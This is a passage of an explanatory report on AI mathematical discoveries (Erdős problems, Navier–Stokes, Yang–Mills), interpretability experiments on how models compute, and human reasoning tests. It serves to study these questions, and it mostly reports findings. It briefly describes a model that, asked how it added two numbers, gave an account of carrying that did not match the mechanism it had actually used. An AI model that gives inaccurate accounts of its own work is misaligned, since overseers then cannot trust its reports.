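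This rules out copying, but a model may still have combined methods that were all in its training data. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that even a famously difficult problem may need only a small change to existing methods, one that everyone had missed, and that experts can take a long time to decide whether a proof contains a significant new idea. They also repeat several complaints from a 2026 lecture by the mathematician Terence Tao: people announce successes and not failures, often don't disclose the cost or the number of attempts, and rarely publish their prompts, so others can't tell how much a mathematician guided the model.

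### The unit distance problem

In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had solved a problem that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed in 1946. The problem is to find how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart if you place n points on a flat surface.

A row of points gives n − 1 pairs. A square grid gives about 2n, since most points have four neighbours and each pair involves two points. Erdős did better by shrinking the grid. Moving five squares sideways on a grid covers a distance of 5, and so does moving three across and four up, because 3² + 4² = 5². Counting every direction, there are 12 such moves. If the grid lines are a fifth of a unit apart, each move is exactly one unit long, so a point away from the edge has 12 partners and there are about 6n pairs. Other spacings allow more. For large grids the number of pairs reaches

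n^(1 + C / log log n)

where C is a constant. Since log log n grows without limit, though very slowly, the extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better. The model proved that for infinitely many values of n, some arrangement has at least

n^(1 + δ)

pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero. Will Sawin, a Princeton mathematician, then showed that δ can be 0.014. This is a tiny gain in practice. At that rate, multiplying the number of points by 10¹⁰⁰ gives each point only about 25 times as many partners on average. But the conjecture said that no fixed gain was possible, so it is false. The exact answer is still unknown, because the best upper limit, from 1984, is about n^(4/3).

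Erdős's grid corresponds to a number system called the Gaussian integers, in which the move of three across and four up is the number 3 + 4i, where i is the square root of −1. The number of moves of a given length depends on how numbers factorise in that system. The model replaced the Gaussian integers with more complicated number systems whose extra symmetries create many more differences of length one. It then proved that suitable systems exist, with tools that specialists in algebraic number theory knew well but had not expected to matter for points on a plane.

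### How original was the proof?

OpenAI says the model was a general-purpose reasoning model that was not trained specifically for mathematics or aimed at this problem. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science, names the person who ran the model and two people who verified the proof, and notes that the paper has no human authors. OpenAI also asked outside mathematicians to examine the proof. Nine of them published a shorter and somewhat more general version, with their individual comments, in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026).

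Several mathematicians were impressed. Tim Gowers, a Fields Medalist, called the result a milestone in AI mathematics, and the number theorist Arul Shankar wrote that current models can have "original ingenious ideas" and carry them out. Daniel Litt called it the first autonomous AI result he found exciting in itself, according to Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s math breakthrough played to AI’s strengths*. OpenAI chose which comments to put in its announcement, but the mathematicians' paper also contains reservations. Its abstract traces crucial ideas in the argument, at least in retrospect, to earlier number theorists. Thomas Bloom's surprise was "dampened slightly" when he learned that the result was a disproof, and further when he saw the construction, The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* reports.

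Most people who worked on the problem believed Erdős was right, and few spent long looking for a counterexample. Jacob Tsimerman, another of the nine, says in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* that AI systems can try all the known methods and "play for longer and in more treacherous waters" than mathematicians can. The model's contribution was probably to find that known tools from one field could settle a question in another, and then to work through a long construction with little early sign that it would succeed. Mathematicians do a lot of their own research this way. Coming up with the idea that those tools might apply also looks very much like the abduction that Larson thought computers could not do.

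Bloom asked whether the proof had taught people anything about the problem, and answered "a moderated yes". He expected number theorists to look for similar constructions elsewhere in geometry. *The sum-product conjecture is false for real numbers* (2026), a paper on another of Erdős's conjectures, already cites the nine mathematicians' version.

A sceptic can accept all of this and still doubt that the model reasoned. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati suggests that reasoning models perform "approximate retrieval", which he places between pattern matching and reasoning but closer to pattern matching. In his view, a model learns from many examples what reasoning steps look like and combines similar ones into a plausible result, which something else can then verify. But Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told the magazine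 that the model worked only through its chain of thought, without software to check its proof. An 18-page argument fails if one essential step is wrong, so the way the model combined steps must have depended on whether each one followed. Outsiders can't easily investigate further because OpenAI has released only a rewritten summary of the chain of thought. If approximate retrieval can produce a correct proof that experts had missed for 80 years, then calling it retrieval does little to help us predict what the model will be unable to do.

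### How often do models succeed?

OpenAI found the proof while trying a model on a collection of Erdős's problems, but did not say in its announcement how many the model had failed to solve. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented "a selection" of further results. The programmer Willison (2026) noted that the company claimed to have spent less than $2,000 on each result but did not say how many other problems it had spent that much on without success.

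Epoch AI, a research organisation, measured what share of 68 unsolved conjectures AI models could prove or disprove. Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, chose the conjectures from the 652 problems still open. He picked ones he considered especially interesting and difficult, and required that a solution to any of them would deserve a paper in a high-level journal if a person had found it. Each model had one attempt at each conjecture, with a budget of $300, 72 hours of working time, no internet access and no human help. It had to write its proof or disproof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

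Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, or 3%. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Epoch then gave Astra more attempts, with varying setups and larger budgets, and it solved five in all.

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
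| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Problem 1 is about sets of whole numbers in which every selection has a different total. The set 1, 2, 4, 8 has this property, and so does 3, 5, 6, 7, whose largest member is smaller. In 1931, Erdős asked how small the largest of n such numbers can be. He conjectured that it could never fall below some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ, and mathematicians had found sets whose largest member was about 22% of 2ⁿ. Astra disproved the conjecture by showing that for any fraction, however small, some set has a largest member below that fraction of 2ⁿ.

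Astra solved problems 74 and 126 every time, and on a first look Adamczewski and Bloom think its solutions to each problem use three distinct arguments. That is some evidence that it didn't depend on a single lucky find. It solved problems 548 and 571 in one of three attempts each, so a test with one attempt per problem can easily miss what a model can do. But Epoch also made 172 further attempts at 56 of the unsolved problems, and all failed, so Astra's chance of success per attempt must be well below one in three for most of those. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 per solved problem.

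Requiring Lean probably lowers the scores, since a model may find a correct argument and then run out of money while formalising it. The unit distance proof is 18 pages, but a later version in Lean took 1.2 million lines, mainly because Lean's library lacked a deep result that the written proof could cite.

The September score also reflects only one point in time. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the test's web page, reports that people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October. That 25% is not a score on the test, because many of the solutions came from OpenAI, which used a newer model and worked outside Epoch's fixed budget.

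### The Navier–Stokes claim

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians did not know whether, under these equations, a fluid that starts out moving smoothly in three dimensions could reach unlimited speed in a finite time. This was one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (September 2026) announced a proof that a fluid can reach unlimited speed in a finite time if it starts at rest and a smooth force acts on it.

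About 10,000 copies of an unreleased model, running as agents that communicated with one another, found the proof in 88 hours. OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). People guided the work more than they had with the unit distance problem. OpenAI's researchers asked some groups of agents to prove that the motion stays smooth and others to prove that it can break down. When one group solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, the researchers moved agents from the other Millennium problems and gave them that solution. They also had another AI system collect useful ideas from each group and share them with the others.

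Mathematicians were already close to an answer. Science News' *AI may have solved one of math's biggest puzzles, raising controversy* reports that Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had solved a version without viscosity but with an outside force, and that rumours about their work prompted OpenAI's effort. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw that work before its release, and that the proofs differ significantly. But it says it can't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped to improve its models. Even when a problem is unsolved, a model's training data can include unpublished ideas about it.

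Mathematicians who spoke to NPR for *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) believe the proof is correct but have learned little from its 166 pages. James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician, said it was "very difficult to really extract any human understanding" from it.

OpenAI also published a proof in Lean, but *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) found that it does not match the written proof. One estimate in the written proof controls a function using four extra derivatives, which measure rates of change, while the closest statement in Lean needs five, making it weaker. Elsewhere the two proofs use different arguments to reach different bounds. The Lean proof therefore supports the theorem but does not guarantee that the written argument is right. Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the written argument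 is wrong, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs.

A small example shows how this can happen. Bastounis and colleagues gave Astra a false proof of a true statement, that

x³ − x² − x + 1

is never negative when x is at least −1. The false proof factorised this as (x − 1)(x + 1)², when the correct factors are (x − 1)²(x + 1). They asked for the same argument in Lean, and Astra returned a valid proof with the correct factors. The model had evidently found a way to prove the statement, but anyone who took its output as a check on the original argument would have drawn the wrong conclusion.

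### 722 manuscripts

In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. It had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. If each group answered one problem, the success rate would be about 9%, but this is a rough estimate because a group can contain several results and OpenAI may have left out minor successes. Some of the problems mattered to experts. Hugo Duminil-Copin, a Fields medallist, found that the release settled 16 problems he had spent years on, according to the Czech outlet e15's *Špičkový matematik se v noci rozplakal*.

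Many of the manuscripts come with Lean proofs. For those, reviewers mainly still need to check whether the formal statement matches what mathematicians intended and whether the written argument is also sound. The others depend on human review, which has barely begun. OpenAI warns that some of them could contain errors, and its advisory group of mathematicians has not endorsed the findings.

How the model produced the results is also uncertain. OpenAI says that nearly all of the papers came from a single prompt to a single agent, but it hasn't released the prompts. Andrew Sutherland, an MIT mathematician quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, thinks people should treat that claim as unverified until others can use the model and replicate the results. His doubt is about how much help the model had, which doesn't affect whether a Lean proof is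 valid. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, two of the best-known results, one on the Riemann zeta function and one on a case of the Hodge conjecture, did not follow the standard procedure. People also edited the one on the zeta function for readability.

Later that month OpenAI announced a proof of the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension and a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how fast algorithms can be. It published both for others to examine. It also claimed to have solved part of another Millennium problem by proving that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, has a sound mathematical basis. On 10 November a committee of five physicists accepted this proof after checking that the Lean version, about a million lines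 long, corresponds to the problem. The committee has not released the 1,147-page written proof, which its members "do not claim to fully understand", according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. The proof builds on methods that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. The physicist Edward Witten thinks ten people like Balaban could have finished it by the 1990s. He believes no such groundwork exists for the other half of the problem, which he guesses is "pretty far off".

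### Research without a proof checker

Mathematics is unusual because a computer can check a proof. In most sciences, somebody has to decide whether an experiment answers the question and whether the result means what it seems to mean.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave research questions from two unpublished papers on AI to agents running Claude Opus 4.8. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors, who knew the questions best, rejected both results. A further run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had a similar outcome. Two papers are too few to estimate a success rate, and the original authors may have favoured their own approach.

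In biology, the evidence is harder to interpret because people disagree about who contributed what. Reuters reported in September 2026 that Anthropic said Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. A research group in Copenhagen then said it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude, as The New York Times reported in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* If the group is right, an important part of the discovery came from people. Claude may still have made a real contribution, but outsiders can't judge how large it was without knowing what the researchers told Claude and what Claude added.

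### Finding, choosing and judging

The evidence that AI systems can find proofs is now very strong. They have settled questions that experts tried and failed to answer, so they can do more than repeat solutions people have already found. In many cases, a computer has checked every step of the proof. Success is still uncommon on an arbitrary hard problem with a small budget.

There is much less evidence about whether AI systems can choose research problems. Erdős, the Clay Institute, or researchers at an AI company chose every mathematical problem described here. Adamczewski and Bloom say that their test measures solving problems, not finding them. They cite Litt, who often finds it much harder to work out what the key lemmas (smaller results used to prove a larger one) should say than to prove them. A model that writes a long proof has to choose its own lemmas, so it does some of this work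 within a problem that somebody else has set. But none of these tests measure whether a model can decide which problems are worth years of a field's attention.

Lean can verify that a proof is valid, but people still had to confirm that the formal statement of Yang–Mills matched the problem, decide which of Erdős's questions mattered, and work out what they could learn about geometry from the unit distance proof. OpenAI's researchers also decided, based on the agents' progress on fluids without viscosity, that Navier–Stokes was the most promising problem to pursue. A model might be able to make such judgements, but we can't tell from these results, because people made the judgements.

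## What happens inside a model when it reaches an answer?

The model-based account of understanding requires that a model's internal workings capture the structure of the problem. A correct proof or a solved puzzle doesn't show whether they do, so interpretability researchers try to find out by examining those workings.

Anyone who has a model's weights can see every number it computes, but there are billions of these numbers and none has a label. As a model processes text, each layer turns one long list of numbers into another. Researchers want to know what these numbers, called activations, represent and do.

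### Reading activations and changing them

Researchers usually read activations with a probe, a small program trained to predict some fact from them. A well-known example comes from Othello, a game in which players place black and white discs on 64 squares and flip the opponent's discs that they trap between their own. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer on lists of moves, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. A probe could still predict from the activations which squares held black discs and which held white ones. Neel Nanda and two colleagues later found that a simpler probe was enough if they trained it to distinguish the discs of the player about to move from the opponent's, instead of black from white.

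But activations can contain information that the model doesn't use. So researchers also change the activations and see whether the model's answer changes as their explanation predicts. When Li and colleagues altered the activations so that they represented one disc as the opposite colour, the model mostly predicted moves that would be legal on the altered board. The model was evidently using its representation of the board to help predict moves.

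Any large enough change will disrupt a model, so a wrong answer after an intervention is weak evidence. A new answer that is correct for the altered problem is much stronger evidence.

### Addition on a circle

The most complete explanation of this kind is of a very small network. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained single-layer transformers to do modular addition, which is addition on a clock. On a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 is 2, because the count starts again after 12. Their main network worked on a clock with 113 numbers, from 0 to 112, where 100 + 50 is 37.

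The network turned out to represent each number as an angle and to add the angles. On a 12-hour clock, each hour is 30°, so 9 is 270° and 5 is 150°. The total is 420°, which is a full turn plus 60°, and 60° is 2 o'clock. The network represents an angle by its sine and cosine, and to get the sine and cosine of the total it uses two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

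sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

With x = 270° and y = 150°, these give

cos(x + y) = 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5

sin(x + y) = (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87

which are the cosine and sine of 60°. To turn this back into a number, the network gives each possible answer a score,

cos(x + y − z)

where z is the angle of that answer. The score is 1 when the angles match. In the example, 2 scores 1, its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.87, and 8, on the opposite side of the clock, scores −1.

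With 113 numbers on the clock, neighbours are only about 3° apart, so the right answer would score 1 and the next number 0.998. The network avoids such near-ties by doing the calculation at five frequencies, which make each step round the circle 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52 times as large, and adding the scores. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the next number scores about −2.

The network looks up the angles for each number, which takes 113 entries, and calculates the answer from them rather than looking up the sum in a table. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums, and Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30% of them. A table of those would have no entries for the other 8,900 or so, but the network got nearly all of them right.

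The researchers confirmed this by altering the network. Removing the five frequencies reduced its performance to chance, while removing all the others improved it slightly. They also replaced 433 of the network's 512 neurons with the simple formulas their explanation assigned to them, without affecting accuracy.

For the first 1,400 passes through the data, the same network had behaved much more like a look-up table, memorising the sums in its training set. Over the next 8,000 passes, the circular method gradually formed, but test scores gave no sign of this because the network still did badly on new sums. Its score on them shot up only later, as the memorised answers faded. The training procedure penalised large weights, and the researchers think this favoured the circular method, which needs smaller weights than memorising does.

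*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that changing the training settings can produce networks that do modular addition by quite different mechanisms. But *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the trigonometric method again in a network that does the sums with images.

Networks long seemed to use a messier method for modular multiplication. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to researchers' use of mathematics suited to addition. According to the paper, a different tool shows that the network turns multiplication into addition, much as a slide rule does. On a clock with seven numbers, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so multiplying them means adding the exponents to get 3⁵, which is 5. If researchers find no clear structure inside a model, they may have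 looked for the wrong kind.

Clock arithmetic is a very narrow subject, and the analysis took a great deal of manual work. But within that subject, the network meets the model-based standard about as clearly as EQUATION does for falling objects, and nobody wrote the formula into it.

### From Dallas to Austin

Nobody has fully explained how a large language model reaches its answers. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) examines particular answers by Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model that Anthropic released in 2024. Single neurons are hard to interpret because each is involved in many unrelated things. The researchers used a method from a companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, to train a "replacement model" that imitates the original with 30 million features. Each feature is active only occasionally, often for a recognisable concept such as Texas. For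 a given prompt, the researchers traced which features influenced which, then tested their explanation by changing activations in the original model.

When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answers "Austin". The researchers found that features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and that these, together with features for "capital", led to "Austin". They then suppressed the Texas features and activated the ones for California, which they had found with a question about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento". A link between Dallas and Austin memorised from a similar sentence wouldn't explain why the new answer was the capital of California. The researchers also found a shortcut operating alongside the two-step route.

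Here the model combined two facts without writing out the middle step. The models that Balesni, Korbak and Evans tested could not do this with invented facts from separate documents. Texts about Dallas, Texas and Austin are common, so perhaps the model can do this only with facts that appeared many times in its training data.

Lindsey and colleagues also asked the model for a rhyming couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". The model's second line ended in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, even though it produces one token at a time. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line leading up to "habit". In a random sample of 25 other poems, they activated the features for "rabbit" or "green", and the model ended the line with that word 70% of the time.

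For the sum 36 + 59, the model used two routes in parallel. One produced a rough total, near 92. The other dealt only with the last digits, where a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 led to a feature for totals ending in 5. Together they gave 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. The last-digit feature is effectively an entry in a look-up table, like the sums children learn by heart. But when the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the usual method of carrying the 1.

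The model also uses this entry when there is no explicit sum. In a list of academic references, it had to predict the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, and 1959 + 36 is 1995. The same feature was active, and when the researchers replaced it with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the model predicted 1998. Here the model used a memorised fact as one part of a more general procedure, so memorisation alone doesn't show that a model is only reciting.

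The researchers acknowledge that their method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published cases are successes that capture only a small part of the mechanism. They found planned rhymes in about half of the poems they examined, either because the model doesn't always plan or because the method missed the plan. The replacement model is an imperfect copy of the original, and the researchers can't use it to explain why attention moves information from one token to another. Some interventions were also unnatural. To make the model give synonyms instead of opposites, they had to activate the synonym features at six times their usual strength. The cases are good evidence that a language model can combine facts and plan ahead internally, but they don't show how often it does.

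### A shared workspace

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) describes another way of reading activations, tested mainly on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers calculated how a small change to the activations in a given layer would affect the probability of each token, either immediately or later in the text, and averaged this over 1,000 prompts. This gave them a pattern of activations for every token in the model's vocabulary. When the pattern for "spider" is present, the model is ready to use the word, even if it never does.

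For instance, the prompt might be "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but its pattern was present in the model's middle layers. When the researchers replaced it with the pattern for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions of this type, swapping in a randomly chosen replacement produced the answer that fit the replacement 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

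Swapping the animals might have changed the answer only because the pattern for "ant" contains some of the pattern for "6". To check this, the researchers also swapped the patterns for the answers. Swapping the animals worked only if they did it earlier in the network, which suggests that the model identifies the animal before it works out the number of legs. They saw a similar order in arithmetic. While Claude Opus 4.5 was working out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the patterns for 21, 42 and 49 ranked highest in successively later layers.

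Different parts of the model can use the same pattern. When researchers replaced the pattern for France with the one for China, the model gave China's capital, main language or continent, depending on the question. But across a wider range of concepts and questions, such swaps worked in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the researchers doubled their strength. They tended to fail where the original pattern had been weak.

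Finding a pattern in a model's activations doesn't show that the model is using it for the task at hand. In one experiment, researchers gave a model a passage in Spanish, and the pattern for "Spanish" was present whatever the task. They then replaced it with the pattern for "French". Asked for a famous author in the language of the passage, the model now named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish, so it was using the pattern only to answer the question about authors.

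Gurnee and colleagues compare these patterns to the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists think makes a small amount of information available to many processes in the brain. The patterns account for less than 10% of the variation in the model's activations. When the researchers removed the ten strongest patterns at each position, across many layers, the model could hardly answer two-step questions, but it classified the sentiment of texts and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before. It did better on school maths problems when it could write out its working, presumably because it then had less to hold in its activations.

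The researchers acknowledge that the comparison with the brain has limits. A language model has no clear equivalent of the feedback loops the theory describes, and the researchers take no position on whether it experiences anything. Their method also finds only concepts that fit into a single token, so it probably misses a good deal.

### Taxi routes without a map

Other experiments have found models that predict very well but show little sign of a coherent picture of their subject. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for journeys in Manhattan, based on records of taxi rides. Their map had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. The transformers found valid routes between intersections, and usually the shortest ones. Nearly 100% of the turns they predicted were possible, and their activations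 appeared to encode the taxi's current location.

These results don't show that the models had learned the map, and the researchers use a simple game to explain why. Players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full. Suppose that each column holds 1,000 discs and that a program picks a column at random every time. A move is illegal only if the column is already full, which is rare until near the end, so the program's moves are legal in more than 99% of positions even though it uses no information about the board.

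So Vafa and colleagues looked further ahead than the next turn. A model that has learned the map should treat two routes to the same intersection as equivalent, because the same directions are possible afterwards however the taxi got there. It should also tell apart routes that end at different intersections, because some series of turns should be possible from one and not from the other. By these measures, the transformers were very far from having learned the map.

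The researchers also reconstructed the street map that each model's directions implied. The maps looked little like Manhattan, with streets running in impossible directions and flyovers passing above other streets. As a result, the models' route-finding broke down when the researchers forced detours that a driver who knew the city could have handled. The models had apparently learned a great many routes without learning how the streets fit together.

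The models passed two common tests for a world model, since their next steps were nearly always valid and their activations seemed to contain the taxi's location. The Othello probes should therefore be interpreted with caution too. The results don't undermine the Texas and spider swaps in the same way, because in those experiments researchers changed the activations and got the answer that fitted the change. But each swap tests only one question, and a model could pass many such tests even if its knowledge didn't form a consistent whole.

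### Orbits without gravity

In the early 1600s, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which let astronomers predict where a planet would be but didn't explain why. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity that applies to much else besides:

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

Here F is the force between two objects, m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. If the distance doubles, the force falls to a quarter.

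In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a transformer that predicts orbits has learned Newtonian mechanics. They trained one on the positions of planets in simulated solar systems, and it predicted orbits accurately even in systems it had not seen. They then trained it further, on a small number of examples, to predict the force on a planet. A model that already represented orbits in Newton's terms should have needed only a few examples, but this one predicted the forces poorly. When the researchers used a program to search for a formula that fitted its predictions, they got a nonsensical law of gravity, and a different one for different samples of the data.

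They designed a more general test on the same principle, which they also applied to Othello. The researchers made up many small tasks in which the right answer depends only on the position on the board. After a little training on each task, a model that uses the board position should give the same answer for any two lists of moves that lead to the same position, and often different answers when the positions differ. The Othello models did poorly. They tended to treat two positions as the same if the same moves were legal next, even when the discs were in different places. Models that did better on the test also did better when the researchers trained them for new tasks that depended on the board.

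This is hard to reconcile with the view that Othello models simply represent the board internally. A model probably does represent the board to some extent and use it to predict moves, but relies more on the list of legal moves when it learns something new, since that is what its original training rewarded.

The orbit experiment sets a demanding standard, because a model can predict an elliptical orbit without any notion of force, as Kepler did, and Newton had evidence from more than the planets. The transformer's failure to find Newton's law is therefore unsurprising. Its lack of any single law of its own is more telling, as it behaved as if it had different rules of thumb for different cases. More data doesn't seem to solve the problem. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) points out that no gravitational force emerged even in a transformer the size of GPT-2 trained on 20 billion tokens of orbits,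 and that the reason was still unclear.

Differences in training may explain why the orbit and taxi models did not learn a single compact method, as the modular addition model did. Memorised sums did not help that model with new ones, and the penalty on large weights favoured a compact method. But a patchwork of rules was apparently good enough to predict orbits and taxi routes, so training put little pressure on those models to find anything better.

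### Steps and patterns in the same model

If some models learn general procedures and others collect rules of thumb, what decides which it will be? Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026), in *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning*, argue that these are two ends of a spectrum and that much depends on how the training text is laid out. Their main example is solving equations such as

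−4(2x + 13) + 10 = −122

A textbook would write out a new equation after each step:

1. Subtract 10 from both sides: −4(2x + 13) = −132
2. Divide both sides by −4: 2x + 13 = 33
3. Subtract 13 from both sides: 2x = 20
4. Divide both sides by 2: x = 10

Each line of the working contains everything that the next step needs. If you had only "2x + 13 = 33", you could finish the problem without knowing where it came from. If the working listed only the operations ("subtract 10, divide by −4") and left out the new equations, you would have to go back to the original problem and keep track of everything done to it since before you could choose the next operation. Nadgir and colleagues predict that a model will learn to reason step by step from text that includes the equations, but will rely on the overall look of the problem if the text lists only the operations.

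This is because there are far fewer steps than ways of combining them. For example, if solutions pass through ten stages with three possible equations at each, and any equation can lead to any of the three at the next stage, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 different solutions but only 81 different steps, nine between each stage and the next. A model that has learned the 81 steps can produce solutions it has never seen. The researchers prove that covering 95% of the solutions takes, on average, at most 20 times as many random examples as there are steps, or 1,620 here. In an experiment with artificial data, transformers learned more than 95% of the possible solutions after training on as few as one in 100 billion of them.

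They then trained copies of a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on 50,000 equations each, with different kinds of working.

| Working in the training examples | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| A new equation after every operation | 97.3% |
| Operations only | 58.7% |
| No working, just the answer | 56.4% |

Listing only the operations was hardly better than writing nothing. The copy trained on full working also stayed accurate on problems up to the longest in its training data, but the copy trained on operations alone got much worse as problems became longer.

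To test whether the written steps led to the answer, Nadgir and colleagues changed the text, much as others change activations. They replaced an equation partway through the working with one from a different problem. The copy trained on full working usually went on to solve the new equation, so its answer depended on the line before. This dependence also made it fragile. When they inserted random operations, such as adding 5 to both sides, it often made a mistake and carried it through to the end. With a 30% chance of an interruption at each step, it got 190 problems right, compared with 428 for the copy trained on operations alone. That copy was more robust because its answers depended less on its working. Even without interruptions, about 17% of its correct answers came after incorrect steps.

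A second experiment used stories in which people move objects around, and the model had to say where someone would look for an object. One copy of the model restated who believed what after each event and got 86.6% right. Another copy wrote almost as much but described only the changes, and it got 43.8% right, so the benefit didn't come simply from writing more.

This may help explain why the same model can do well at algebra and badly at altered riddles. Textbooks are full of algebra worked out line by line, while a riddle usually comes with only an answer. However, the experiments used a small model and artificial problems, and the researchers inferred pattern recognition from what the models wrote, without tracing it inside them.

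They did find signs of the same structure in larger models. They restricted Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B so that the models could refer back only to the question and the most recent part of their own chain of thought. With about a tenth of the usual length available, both kept roughly 90% of their accuracy on school maths problems and 80% on harder ones. On graduate-level science questions, the larger model kept 80% but the smaller one only 65%. It mattered that the text was recent, because the smaller model got almost none of the maths problems right when given an equally long random selection of its earlier working instead. These models could therefore usually continue without rereading their earlier steps, though the science questions seem to need more of them.

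## Does human reasoning differ in kind from pattern matching?

Psychologists have tested human reasoning since the 1960s and found that the subject of a problem often affects how people reason about it, even when its structure stays the same. Yet people who say that a model only matches patterns usually mean that humans do something better, which is to reason from a problem's structure whatever its subject.

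### Four cards

The British psychologist Peter Wason devised the best-known test. Four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, show A, K, 4 and 7. Somebody claims that if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other. Which cards do you have to turn over to check?

Only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule, so you can take the cards one at a time:

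- A might have an odd number on the back, so you turn it over.
- K is not a vowel, and the rule doesn't cover consonants. You leave it.
- 4 is even. A vowel on the back would fit the rule, and so would a consonant, so you leave it too.
- 7 might have a vowel on the back, which would break the rule. You turn it over.

The answer is A and 7. Bruckmaier, Krauss and colleagues (2021), in *Tversky and Kahneman’s Cognitive Illusions*, report that five of the first 128 students Wason asked got it right, while 46% chose A and 4. Some people turned over the 7, found an A, and still told Wason they hadn't needed to choose it.

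Wason thought that people were looking for cards that could confirm the rule, but a small change to the rule suggests that they just choose the cards it mentions, a habit psychologists call matching bias. Suppose that a card with a vowel must *not* have an even number. A vowel with an even number now breaks the rule, so the right answer is A and 4. Someone trying to confirm this rule would choose A and 7, but people still tend to choose A and 4. The habit that led them to the wrong answer under the original rule now leads them to the right one.

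People do much better when the rule is a familiar social one. Suppose that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21, and each of four cards shows a person's drink or age: beer, soda, 25 and 16. You check the beer drinker and the 16-year-old. In 1982 the psychologists Richard Griggs and James Cox asked people to imagine being police officers looking for under-age drinkers, and 75% solved the puzzle, as Nautilus reports.

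It is debatable whether this is the same task. With the letters and numbers, you are checking whether a claim is true, while in the bar you take the rule for granted and look for someone who has broken it, which may be easier to understand. But the cards you need are the same, so a person who applied a general rule for "if" should find them in both cases. Training in logic helps less than you might expect. *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024) cites a study in which even academic mathematicians got less than half of the abstract versions right.

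### Roses and mice

A syllogism is an argument that draws a conclusion from two premises. It is valid if the conclusion must be true whenever the premises are. Here are two:

- All flowers have petals. All roses have petals. Therefore, all roses are flowers.
- All insects need oxygen. All mice need oxygen. Therefore, all mice are insects.

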